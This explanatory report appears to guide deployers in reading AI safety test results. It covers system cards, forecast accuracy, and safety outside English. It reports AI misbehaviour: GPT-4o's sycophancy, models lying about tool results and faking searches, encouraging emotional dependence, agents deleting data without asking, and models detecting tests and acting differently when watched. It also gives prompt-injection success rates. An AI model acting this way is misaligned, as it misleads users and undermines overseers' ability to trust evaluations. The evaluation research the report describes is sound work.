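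| Claude Opus 5.5, summary | not stated | not stated | Some scenarios for a test of unauthorised actions are based on deployments |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, summary | not stated | not stated | Scores for misleading behaviour are most useful for comparing models |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, summary | not stated | not stated | Election requests are based on patterns in real use |

The entries apply only to the descriptions in the first column. Anthropic refers readers to the full system cards for complete results, so a deployer should check those and then ask the company before concluding that nobody tested a language.

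A few details suggest which country the testers had in mind. Anthropic illustrates its test of political fairness with a request about healthcare written once from a Democratic and once from a Republican point of view. The claude.ai instructions for conversations about eating disorders refer users to the helpline of the National Alliance for Eating Disorders, an American organisation. A service in Nigeria would need a different number even if its users wrote in English.

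Anthropic has tested some models in several languages. *Section 8*, a third-party summary of part of the system card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, reports minimal differences between seven languages, including Arabic. This is encouraging for speakers of those languages, but the strength of the evidence depends on the number of prompts. A developer needs about 2,300 prompts in each language to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 1% and 2%, and about 280 to detect a difference between 1% and 5%. With 50 prompts per language, a report of "minimal differences" would be weak evidence that the failure rates are similar.

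A perfect score also leaves the true failure rate uncertain. Haiku 5.5 responded safely to all 300 harmful election requests, but its true failure rate on requests like these could still be as high as 1%. If 30 of the 300 had been in Hausa, its failure rate on such requests in Hausa could still have been almost 10%.

Totals can hide weak topics as well as weak languages. In the same test of single requests, *Section 8* gives Mythos Preview a harmless response rate of 97.84%, compared with 99.27% for Opus 4.6. Almost all of the gap came from one category, illegal and controlled substances, where Mythos Preview failed more than 25% of the time and Opus 4.6 less than 5%. Because the gap was over 20 points in that category but only 1.43 points overall, the category can make up no more than about 7% of the prompts. At a drug advice charity, half of the harmful requests might be about drugs, and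 Mythos Preview would then fail on more than 12.5% of all harmful requests, compared with the 2.2% implied by the published total.

Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, recommend that developers publish the worst result for any language alongside the average. They recalculated an older comparison of four models in ten languages, in which a higher score means fewer harmful responses. Vicuna, an early open model, averaged 69.3 but scored 94.0 in English and 18.4 in Bengali. ChatGPT had a higher average than Google's PaLM-2 (85.6 against 82.2) but a lower score in Bengali (62.6 against 78.1). Someone who used the averages to choose between those two for a Bengali service would have picked the one that gave more harmful responses in Bengali. The models are from 2022 and 2023, so these scores can't be used to judge current ones, but current averages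 can hide the same kind of reversal.

### Conversations and the product around the model

A test with single messages measures the model's first reply. That may be enough for a search box, but people who talk to a chatbot about suicide or violence often reveal their intent only gradually. OpenAI has a separate set of such conversations for testing Astra, in which usually no single message reveals the user's intent. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 responded harmlessly to every harmful single-message request in its child safety test. In longer conversations, it sometimes went along with an innocent-sounding story and refused only when the bad intent became clear.

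In these long conversations, another AI model usually plays the user. In the longer election test, that model followed instructions from Anthropic's policy experts and tried over several messages to get Claude to break the rules. Haiku 5.5 responded appropriately throughout 99% of the conversations in one product setting and 98% in another. The remaining 1% or 2% is the failure rate with simulated users who were all determined manipulators, and ordinary voters may cause failures less often or in other ways.

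Developers also report attack success in different units. OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in a web page or other material that the model reads. That figure is an average per query, and it means that 0.21% of the injections succeeded. Anthropic instead reports the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts, which was 7.1% for Haiku 5.5. The 0.21% and 7.1% are not comparable, because the two companies used different tests as well as different units.

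Haiku's 7.1% also combines three kinds of work. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 0.2% of cases when the model was writing code, 4.0% when it was using tools such as a database, and 24.4% when it was operating a computer through its screen. The 4.0% figure is the relevant one for a deployer whose product only looks up customers' orders.

Anthropic runs many of its tests in two settings. One is the API, which developers use to build Claude into their own products, with no system prompt. The other is claude.ai, Anthropic's own chat product, with the company's system prompt. Results can differ enough between the two settings to reverse a ranking. In the political test, Sonnet 5.5 acknowledged other points of view in 41.4% of its answers through the API, and Sonnet 5 did so in 45.7%. On claude.ai, where the system prompt tells the model to engage with different viewpoints, the rates were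 60.2% for Sonnet 5.5 and 52.9% for Sonnet 5. The instructions seem to have had a larger effect on Sonnet 5.5.

Some of Anthropic's fixes exist only in the claude.ai system prompt. Opus 5.5 was more likely than Opus 5 to comment on a user's body when the user shared a picture, for instance on whether a waist was slim enough for modelling, and the system prompt reduced this. A company that builds a fitness app on the API doesn't get that prompt automatically, so the API results are the better starting point for it, although its own system prompt could make the model safer or less safe. Anthropic encourages such developers to add comparable safeguards where users may be in distress.

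A reader also has to find out which safeguards outside the model were on, because this can vary between tests in a single card. OpenAI ran the Production Benchmarks without system-level safeguards, but it ran the tests for users under 18 with the protections for that age group on. It also tested the self-harm and violence conversations with a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations. Results without safeguards probably overstate the failures of ChatGPT, where the safeguards are on. A deployer that uses Astra in its own product needs to ask which of these safeguards are included.

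### The grader, the uncertainty and the version

If a model graded the responses, a reader should look for the grader's sensitivity and specificity, or at least how often it agreed with people, and for the languages in which this was measured. Grading errors affect comparisons between models less than they affect a single model's score, because the same grader's mistakes apply to both models, though not necessarily equally.

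Anthropic discloses that another Claude model grades the political answers. The company also had an AI model review about 4,100 simulated sessions with Sonnet 5.5 for eight kinds of misleading behaviour. Anthropic advises readers to use those scores mainly to compare models, because they include sessions where the behaviour being scored was unlikely to come up. In a test of whether Claude can turn known software flaws into working attacks, the same model carries out the attack and judges whether it used the intended flaw. If the model misunderstands the flaw, it may well misjudge its own attack too. OpenAI's criterion for the Production Benchmarks is that its safety policies don't disallow the response and actions, but OpenAI doesn't say in its description who or what applies that criterion.

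Confidence intervals help when a developer gives them, as OpenAI does for the fixed set of jailbreaks. Otherwise, the reader can often estimate a rough interval from the number of prompts, but repeated runs of the same prompt complicate the count. Anthropic ran 61 harmful coding requests 10 times each on Haiku 5.5, which refused in 84.3% of the runs. If all 610 runs were independent, the 95% interval would be about ±3 percentage points. But runs of the same request tend to have similar outcomes. If they always had the same outcome, the 610 runs would be no more informative than 61, and the interval would be about ±9 points. The actual interval is somewhere in between, so it is hard to say much about the difference between Haiku 5.5 and Opus 5.5, which refused in 81.0% of runs. If both models were given the same requests, the comparison is a little more precise than the separate intervals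 suggest.

Counting attempts rather than scenarios also makes Claude Fable 5.1, another recent Anthropic model, look safer. An automated attacker tried to hijack it 200 times in each of 14 scenarios and succeeded twice in 2,800 attempts, or 0.07%. The two successes came in different scenarios, so the attacker succeeded at least once in 2 of the 14 (14%). The 0.07% figure is roughly the chance that one more attack in these scenarios would succeed. The 14% figure is a useful warning for a deployer whose product resembles none of them, but 14 scenarios are too few to estimate how likely an attacker is to succeed at least once in a new one.

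The last fact to check is which version of the model was tested. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, and Anthropic ran its tests for catastrophic risks on Mythos 5.1, which lacks some of Fable's protections in biology and cybersecurity. This is a sensible way to find out what the model can do, but the results don't measure how often Fable fails as a product. The Astra card's scores for older models may come from later versions than the ones OpenAI first released. OpenAI also advises against comparing scores across cards, because its policies, graders and test sets change.

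Cards change after publication too. On 22 September 2026, nineteen days after releasing Astra, OpenAI corrected the model's results on HealthBench, a test of conversations about health, because the original evaluation had been misconfigured. A health service that read the card before the correction would have relied on the wrong numbers. Deployers should record the date of the card and the exact version of the model, and check both again before launch.

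### How little testing there is outside English

Other developers have also disclosed little about languages. Yong and colleagues examined developers' reports on 24 models near the top of Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' preferences. Twenty of the models supported a wide range of languages, but only five reports described safety training and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) in several languages. The count dates from the first half of 2025, and newer reports may disclose more.

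Developers can't draw on much outside safety research on languages other than English either. Yong and colleagues collected nearly 300 papers published between 2020 and 2024 at Association for Computational Linguistics conferences and workshops, and dropped the 28% that were not about safety. In the rest, papers on English alone outnumbered all others by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024. English appeared almost ten times as often as Chinese, the second most common language. Researchers mostly studied other languages in large groups, which leaves little room to examine problems specific to one language. Afrikaans, for example, appeared in only one paper, which covered about 30 languages.

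About half of the papers that studied only English did not name the language, while every paper that covered another language named it. System cards are a different kind of document, but a deployer who finds no language named in one would be wise to assume that most of the prompts were in English until the developer says otherwise.

The survey probably missed some work, because it included only papers with "safe" or "safety" in the abstract, and a paper on hate speech might use neither word. But Yong and colleagues chose these conferences because they expected more linguistic diversity there than at the main machine learning conferences, so English may dominate the whole field even more than it does the papers they surveyed.

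Published benchmarks cover more languages than this might suggest, but seldom in depth. Mustafa and Wu (2026), in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, reviewed 37 benchmarks from 2019 to 2026, of which 27 test safety and 10 test general abilities such as reasoning. Only 7 of the 27 safety benchmarks focus on low-resource languages, compared with 9 of the 10 ability benchmarks. Low-resource languages are those with little digital text for training and testing. Even Bengali, with about 230 million native speakers, usually counts as one.

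People who test general abilities have gathered good test material in these languages, and Mustafa and Wu suggest that safety researchers could learn from them. They point to BharatBench, for which in-house linguists worked in 22 Indian languages, a scale no safety benchmark for those languages has attempted.

How a benchmark's prompts were written matters as much as how many languages it covers. Native speakers wrote all the material for only 8 of the 37 benchmarks. Two consist entirely of translations from English, two are entirely synthetic, and the other 25 mix methods. A translated prompt mainly tests whether safety training in English carries over to the same request in another language. Tests built from translated prompts can easily miss insults in that language that sound harmless in English.

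These counts are more reliable than the quality scores in the same review. Mustafa and Wu rated the benchmarks from 0 to 2 on nine aspects, such as coverage of dialects and the involvement of local communities. One of them scored all 37 benchmarks and the other rescored 12. They agreed exactly on 51% of the scores and came within one point on 92%, but two people scoring at random would agree exactly 33% of the time and come within one point 78% of the time. Mustafa and Wu looked for benchmarks with multilingual or non-English material and kept English-only ones just for comparison, so low-resource languages would make up an even smaller part of all safety benchmarks.

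For some deployments, there is almost no relevant test evidence. The safety benchmarks in the review largely omit Central Asia, the Indigenous languages of the Americas and much of sub-Saharan Africa. Of the 37 benchmarks, 34 contain only text, so they provide little evidence about a telephone advice line whose callers speak to the model, even if they cover the callers' language.

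## Whether test scores predict failure rates in real traffic

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. Three days later, the company began to withdraw the update, which had made the model sycophantic. As well as flattering users, the model confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

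OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update generally did well in automated tests of the model's behaviour. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of real users, and their ratings and usage suggested that they liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of OpenAI's pre-release tests tracked sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users' reactions and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

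The main problem with the A/B test was that OpenAI measured users' approval, and people often approve of a response that agrees with them. OpenAI had also started training the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the model was likely to do well on a test of approval. The requests came from real users, so an unrepresentative prompt mix was not the main problem.

To find out how often tests mislead a developer, someone has to compare many test results, from more than one release, with what the models later did in use. Williams and colleagues did this at OpenAI for the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before they answer. They used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involve forbidden content, such as harassment or help with self-harm. The other nine are mostly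 kinds of deception, such as inventing the result of a search.

### How to simulate a deployment

The researchers compared OpenAI's usual tests with a new method, deployment simulation, which replays the openings of past conversations to an unreleased model. It has five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the model now in use. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and discard the rest.
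2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Search these responses automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking yet.
4. Have a model grader with fixed instructions label the responses for each known kind of misbehaviour. The failure rate among them is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same grader with the same instructions on real conversations with the new model, and compare the two rates.

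Suppose a user asked GPT-5.2 about a rash and then asked a second question. To simulate GPT-5.4, the researchers would keep both questions and GPT-5.2's first answer, and have GPT-5.4 write the second answer. The prompts come in the same proportions as in ordinary use and include many that no tester would think to write. But the new model writes only one response, in a conversation partly shaped by its predecessor. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

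The usual tests in this comparison use hard prompts from production traffic on which earlier models had failed. OpenAI uses these tests for its system cards and release decisions, according to its *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). They cover nine of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. For each kind, the four models give three changes from one model to the next, so there are 27 cases in which to check whether each method correctly predicted a rise or a fall.

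### Which of two models fails more often

| Change in the real failure rate | Cases | Hard prompts right | Simulation right |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5-fold | 13 | 7 | 12 |
| Smaller | 14 | 9 | 8 |
| All | 27 | 16 | 20 |

Even when used to compare two models, the hard-prompt tests did little better than chance. The simulation was right nearly every time when the real rate changed a lot. Neither method was much use for smaller changes, but a wrong answer also matters less in those cases.

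The simulation's advantage rests on few cases. The two methods disagreed in five of the 13 cases with a large change, and the simulation was right in all five. Three of those five concern extremism, where the hard-prompt test recorded a failure rate of 0.0% for every model and so couldn't predict a rise or a fall. Without extremism, the hard-prompt test was right in 7 of 10 cases and the simulation in 9 of 10. A deployer also can't know before release which rates will change by at least 1.5-fold, so it can't restrict itself to the forecasts that are likely to be right. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reported that the simulation predicted error trends correctly 92% of the time. That figure covers only the 13 cases with a large change, of which the simulation got 12 right. Over all 27 cases it would be 74%.

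The clearest case of a hard-prompt test mispredicting real use is violent wrongdoing (helping with violence or related crimes). Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the failure rate on the test more than doubled, from 1.8% to 4.1%, but in real use it fell by 44%, from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 responses. The simulation also showed a fall, from 26.1 to 14.3.

The segment formula shows how the test result and the real rates can both be correct. Suppose hard requests made up the same share of traffic for both models, and each model failed on them as often as it did on the test. GPT-5.1 failed on 4.1% of hard test prompts but only 0.0197% of all real responses, so hard requests could have made up at most 0.48% of traffic (0.0197% ÷ 4.1%). At that share, GPT-5's failure rate of 1.8% on hard requests would account for at most 8.6 of its 35.2 failures per 100,000 responses. At least three quarters of its failures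 would therefore have come from requests that the test didn't represent. GPT-5.1 would have failed less often on those requests, by enough to outweigh its higher failure rate on hard ones.

Other explanations are possible. OpenAI runs the hard-prompt tests without ChatGPT's safeguards, so a change in those safeguards could lower the real rate without affecting the test. The difference between 1.8% and 4.1% could also be partly due to chance. If the test had only 300 prompts, for instance, the difference would not be statistically significant.

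A hard-prompt score is an even worse guide to how often a model will fail. GPT-5 failed on 5.1% of the hard prompts about self-harm and 5.4% of those about sexual content. In real use, it failed 5.6 times per 100,000 responses on self-harm and 69.4 times on sexual content. The test rate was about 900 times the real rate for self-harm but only 78 times for sexual content, so no single factor converts both scores into real rates.

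### How close the forecasts came

Williams and colleagues publicly registered their forecasts for GPT-5.4 so that nobody could adjust them to fit the results. The table compares some of these forecasts with the rates OpenAI later measured in about 700,000 real conversations. It also shows two simpler forecasts. One assumes the same failure rates as GPT-5.2. The other converts the hard-prompt score into a rate, using the relationship between scores and real rates for the three earlier models. All figures are failures per 100,000 responses.

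| Misbehaviour | From hard prompts | No change from GPT-5.2 | Simulation | Measured in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 47.6 | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 23.7 | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.7 | 13.3 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | none | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Lying about tools | none | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
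| Calculator hacking | none | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The best evidence for the simulation comes from lying about tools (misreporting what a tool returned, or inventing a result), where the rate tripled and the simulation forecast was only 4% too low. Results for non-violent wrongdoing give the strongest reason not to rely on a clean test. GPT-5.4 failed on 0.0% of the hard prompts in that category, which converts to a forecast of 0.7 failures per 100,000, but its failure rate in real use was 16 times the forecast.

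The simulation missed other large changes. For example, the rate at which the model encouraged users to become emotionally dependent on it rose about two and a half times from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, but the simulation forecast a slight fall. This might be the most important result in the table for a service used by lonely or distressed people. GPT-4o had a similar problem, so it is hard to be confident that a simulation would have given a reliable warning in 2025, even with a grader for sycophancy.

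The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The measured rate was 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

To compare the methods over all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, they used a scoring rule that penalises a forecast for making the actual result look surprising:

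score = −[measured rate × ln(forecast) + (1 − measured rate) × ln(1 − forecast)],

where ln is the natural logarithm and a lower score is better. An error of a given proportion costs more for a common kind of misbehaviour than for a rare one. For harassment, for example, the simulation's forecast of 36.5 scored worse than GPT-5.2's rate of 56.0, because the measured rate was 63.4.

By this measure, the simulation did no better on average than assuming that every rate would stay the same (p = 0.66, where a value below 0.05 would usually count as evidence of an improvement). It was closer on 11 of the 20, but its larger errors on fabricated facts and calculator hacking outweighed its much smaller error on lying about tools. Across the 11 kinds of forbidden content, the two methods were almost equally accurate. The paper's explanation is that many rates hardly changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4,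 and the simulation's own bias matters most when there is little change to detect. Where the rate changed by at least 1.5-fold, the simulation was closer in 8 of 11 cases.

The simulation's predictions were more accurate than those from the hard prompts for 6 of 9 kinds of misbehaviour (p = 0.047). This evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests, because the simulation and the analysis both changed along the way. The researchers registered a first set of forecasts before release, for which p was 0.13. After release, but before looking at the results, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts, for which p was 0.006. After seeing the results, they found a mistake that had made the hard-prompt estimates look worse than they were, and correcting it raised p to 0.047. They say that readers should not treat this result as confirmatory. To their credit, they reported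 both this correction and another, of a copying error that had favoured the simulation in its comparison with GPT-5.2's rates.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), published when the model was released, estimates that 99.9534% of responses would comply with the harassment policy, which leaves 46.6 violations per 100,000. OpenAI expected the real rate to be lower because the estimate excluded ChatGPT's other safeguards. The rate in the later study was higher, at 63.4 per 100,000. The grading process may have changed in between, but a deployer would be unwise to treat such a forecast as an upper limit.

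Across all the models, the median error was 1.5-fold, and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The correlation between forecasts and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but some kinds of misbehaviour are hundreds of times as common as others, so even a crude method that only separated common kinds from rare ones would get a high correlation. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were too low for 8 of the 11 kinds of forbidden content. A deployer with a forecast of 10 failures per 100,000 should therefore consider whether it could tolerate 50.

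### Where the errors came from

A simulation can go wrong because the replay differs from the real product or because users send the new model different prompts. To separate the two, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 replay conversations that users had actually had with GPT-5.4. In that replay, the model and the prompts match real use, so any remaining error comes from the environment, meaning the software and tools around the model. Comparing this replay with the one that used GPT-5.2's conversations shows the effect of the prompts. The two effects multiply:

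real rate ÷ forecast = (real rate ÷ rate on GPT-5.4's conversations) × (rate on GPT-5.4's conversations ÷ rate on GPT-5.2's conversations).

The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the biggest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 8 in the 21-fold error for calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was generating the responses with different software from ChatGPT's, a mismatch they have since fixed. If they are right, future simulations should make fewer very large errors, but they have not yet shown this with new forecasts for ChatGPT.

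The figure of 2.5 is encouraging for OpenAI but is weak evidence about a new deployment. It measures how much prompts changed between one group of ChatGPT users and another a few months later. These were probably many of the same people, using the same product for similar purposes. If a health service in northern Nigeria replayed ChatGPT's traffic, those prompts would differ far more from the ones its own users write.

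The rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more between weeks under the same model and product than it changed from that model to the next. Changes in ChatGPT's system prompt may explain some of this variation. The researchers had drawn their prompts from a long period to get broad coverage, but now think the most recent conversations might have been a better choice.

### When a model can tell that it is being tested

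Another advantage of replayed conversations over invented ones is that they don't look like tests. The researchers gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. The giveaways were often simple, such as an exam-style question or an instruction to put the answer in a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests were school assignments or came from users trying out the model.

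A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about being tested while it works, so the researchers also searched the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. In alignment tests, which check whether a model deceives people or cheats on its task, GPT-5.2 wrote that someone was evaluating it in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. It reasoned more broadly about how someone might grade or monitor it in 62% to 76% of those tests and 0.12% of real conversations.

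These differences probably don't explain why the hard-prompt tests predicted real use so poorly. The traditional tests in this experiment were alignment tests, programming tasks and difficult questions, but OpenAI takes its hard prompts from real conversations, so they should look as natural as the replayed ones. The prompt mix seems a likelier explanation, given the violent wrongdoing figures. Evaluation awareness is a bigger concern for tests that place a model in an invented situation to see whether it misbehaves.

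Some evidence suggests that models behave differently when they are aware of being tested. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025), the head of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reports that models did more covert harm when researchers removed their awareness of the test and less when researchers added it. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations*, a paper from a 2026 machine learning conference, argues that conclusions from tests are unsound unless developers deal with this problem. The remedies it discusses include making tests more like real use and suppressing the model's awareness.

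The problem has grown since GPT-5.2. Apollo also tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, and OpenAI reports that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5, and in 50.6% at the highest setting. Apollo found little misbehaviour in Astra but concluded that this wasn't substantial evidence either way, partly because the model so often identified the situation as a test. Apollo also had only three days to test it.

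### Replaying work that involves tools

It is harder to replay the work of an agent, a model that takes actions such as editing files or running commands. One task can involve hundreds of actions, and each result depends on the state of files and networks at that moment. Letting an unreleased model act on the real systems could cause the damage the test is supposed to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had a second language model simulate the tools by making up what each one would have returned.

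This worked badly until they gave the second model a record of the original task, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool results, and read-only access to network services. To check the realism, they showed a judge (another language model) one real and one simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time at first and 49.5% of the time once the second model had all the aids. A perfect imitation would be picked 50% of the time. The experiment used about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI staff had given to Codex, the company's programming agent.

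OpenAI has since applied the method to Astra, using 54,218 tasks from its staff. Astra took seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting stored data without asking, in 34 tasks, and the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 73. But the simulation was less convincing this time. The judge mistook it for real use in 42.6% of comparisons, and Astra showed signs of detecting that it was in a test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original work. The original work came from a mixture of models, so some of the difference may be due to Astra rather than the simulation. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model showed such signs, Astra was still flagged for seriously unwanted actions about 57% less often than Sol. This supports the ranking of the two models more than it supports either failure rate.

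OpenAI regards these results mainly as evidence about its own staff's use of Astra, because outside users give the agent different work. A company that wants an agent to process insurance claims, for example, would have to simulate its own databases and forms to learn much from the same method.

### Public conversations as a substitute

Only developers can replay private conversations with their models. Outside researchers could instead use WildChat, a public collection of 1 million conversations with older versions of ChatGPT. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built it by offering people free access in return for sharing their conversations. Users may have avoided sensitive subjects because they knew others would read what they wrote.

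Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations to each of three models to forecast their failure rates in real traffic. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) shows in more detail where WildChat falls short. Across five OpenAI models, 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate, so if the forecast was 10 failures per 100,000, the real rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 110. The errors were especially large for six kinds of misbehaviour that occur mostly when a model uses tools or carries out long tasks. WildChat contains little tool use and few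 long tasks because its conversations date from 2023 and 2024. About two thirds of the conversations in the sample had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting.

Outside researchers usually can't see a model's chain of thought either. Williams and colleagues found that hiding it from the grader raised the average error for deception and similar behaviour from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, though this could be due to chance. The effect depends on what the grader is looking for. Sheahan and Carroll found that the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, presumably because a confident answer looks the same whether or not the model had doubts.

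Public conversations, unlike private ones, allow comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll ran 10,000 WildChat prompts on 15 models from four companies and asked GPT-5.4 to flag any response it considered misaligned. For 11 of the models, they could compare the resulting ranking with one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes conversations. The two rankings put 53 of 55 pairs of models in the same order. The researchers say they don't know whether this is because ordinary conversations reveal how a model will behave when the stakes are high or because both methods mostly measure general quality. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI grader may favour OpenAI's models. Using a different grader changed the order of only 5 of 105 pairs, but that grader was also from OpenAI.

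### Deployments that the study does not cover

The private conversations came from ChatGPT users who had allowed OpenAI to use their data. The researchers excluded ChatGPT Enterprise accounts, products that other companies build on OpenAI's API, temporary chats and any conversation with an attached file. The main results therefore don't cover deployers that build their own products on the API.

Williams and colleagues also give no breakdown by language, country or type of user in the main results or appendices. A forecast could therefore be accurate overall but miss a serious problem in a small group. If 1 in 1,000 conversations were in Hausa and the model failed ten times as often in Hausa as in other languages, the overall failure rate would be only 0.9% higher than if Hausa were no worse. That difference is far smaller than the forecasts' usual error.

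More data would not easily solve this. At that share, a sample of 700,000 conversations would contain 700 in Hausa. If harassment occurred in Hausa at the overall rate of 63.4 per 100,000 responses, the expected number of cases in those 700 conversations would be less than one. At ten times that rate, it would be about four. Researchers would need to deliberately sample extra Hausa conversations, which would be possible only if enough people already used the model in Hausa.

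Another weakness is that GPT-5 Thinking labelled both the simulated and the real responses, so any consistent mistake would affect both rates in the same way. If it missed half of the unsafe responses in Hausa both before and after release, an otherwise accurate forecast would still match the result, but both figures would be half the true rate. OpenAI had validated its graders for earlier system cards, but the match between forecast and result shows only that the researchers can predict the grader's labels, not that they can predict harm.

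OpenAI says the method also can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Finding new kinds of misbehaviour takes more examples than measuring known ones. In the GPT-5.4 study, the search of real conversations was meant to find any new kind of misaligned behaviour that occurred at least once in about 35,000 responses, and it found none. That threshold assumes that the automated search catches everything that appears ten or more times in the sample. There is little evidence for this assumption. The only new behaviour such a search has found in the four models is calculator hacking, and OpenAI already knew about it when the researchers tested whether the method would have caught it.

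No outside group appears to have published a replication or detailed critique since OpenAI announced the method in June 2026. All the evidence that simulation works comes from OpenAI, which built the models, wrote the rules, supplied the grader and measured the results. Other developers could check the method on their own traffic, and the paper encourages them to test how well public conversations predict it.

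An organisation that already runs a chat service could try the method with its own past conversations, if its users' consent and the law allow it. Unlike ChatGPT's traffic, these would contain prompts from the organisation's own users, in their languages and through its own product. A new service has no past conversations, so it has to rely on specially written tests for its first users.

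## Whether safety in English predicts safety in other languages

A new health service for Hausa speakers has no past user conversations on which to test a model, and the developer's published results will probably be in English. The service could still use those results to estimate how often the model would fail in Hausa if models failed about as often in every language, or if the failure rate changed by a predictable amount from one language to the next. Recent studies give little support for either assumption, though they suggest that an English test can help a deployer choose between models.

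### The largest comparison

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, most of them small and cheap, such as GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers used 315 attack prompts from a public set called MultiJail, in English and in translations into Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean, Thai, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. The prompts cover 18 kinds of harm, such as theft, weapons and child abuse. Most of the models were run at four levels of randomness in word choice, which gave 61 configurations. Each configuration received every version of every prompt ten times, producing about 1.9 million responses in total. Configurations of the same model behaved much alike, so the evidence is closer to 16 cases than to 61.

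GPT-5.2 graded the responses. Two human evaluators agreed with it on 93% and 97% of a sample of 300, but they relied on Google Translate for Swahili, Javanese and four other languages. The researchers also had models from Anthropic and Google grade part of the data, and the three graders disagreed about 16.0% of the Javanese responses, compared with 9.5% of the English ones.

In 22 of the 61 configurations, English had the highest failure rate of the ten languages. These were all 16 configurations of Grok (xAI's model), all four of DeepSeek's and two of the five from Anthropic. OpenAI's models followed the expected pattern more closely and often did worst in Swahili or Javanese. The difference was large for Grok:

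| Language | Grok's failure rate | After removing blocked requests and replies showing incomprehension |
|---|---|---|
| English | 22.0% | 22.3% |
| Javanese | 15.4% | 16.1% |
| Swahili | 14.7% | 15.0% |
| Bengali | 12.3% | 12.5% |

The last column helps check whether Grok seemed safer in Bengali only because it hadn't understood the question. A model grader found signs of incomprehension in 2.2% of the replies in the three low-resource languages. But it counted any refusal as genuine, so it would have missed cases where a model refused because it recognised one alarming word but understood nothing else.

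Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with another set of prompts, XSafety, and English again had the worst results in 22 configurations, this time out of 53. Eight of the Grok configurations no longer showed this pattern, while eight of OpenAI's now did. A deployer therefore can't assume that a company's models are always safer, or always less safe, outside English.

Both sets of prompts were translated from English, and an attack may work best in its original wording. Zhang and colleagues doubt that this explains their result, partly because the pattern varied so much between companies and partly because it appeared in both sets. The second reason is rather weak, since translation could have affected both.

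### Separating the model, the prompt and the language

A high failure rate in Swahili could mean that the model is weak in general, that the prompts are hard, that Swahili is difficult for every model, or that a few prompts cause trouble only in Swahili. To separate these, Zhang and colleagues used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of students and the difficulty of questions from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Here the "students" are model configurations and a safe response counts as a right answer:

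probability of a safe response = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)]),

where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x), which turns any number into a probability. The other symbols are:

- θ, the model's general robustness;
- δ, how much more or less robust that model is in this language than in English;
- β, the hardness of the prompt in English;
- γ, the difficulty of the language for all models and prompts;
- τ, the extra difficulty of this one prompt in this one language;
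- α, how sharply the prompt distinguishes safer models from less safe ones.

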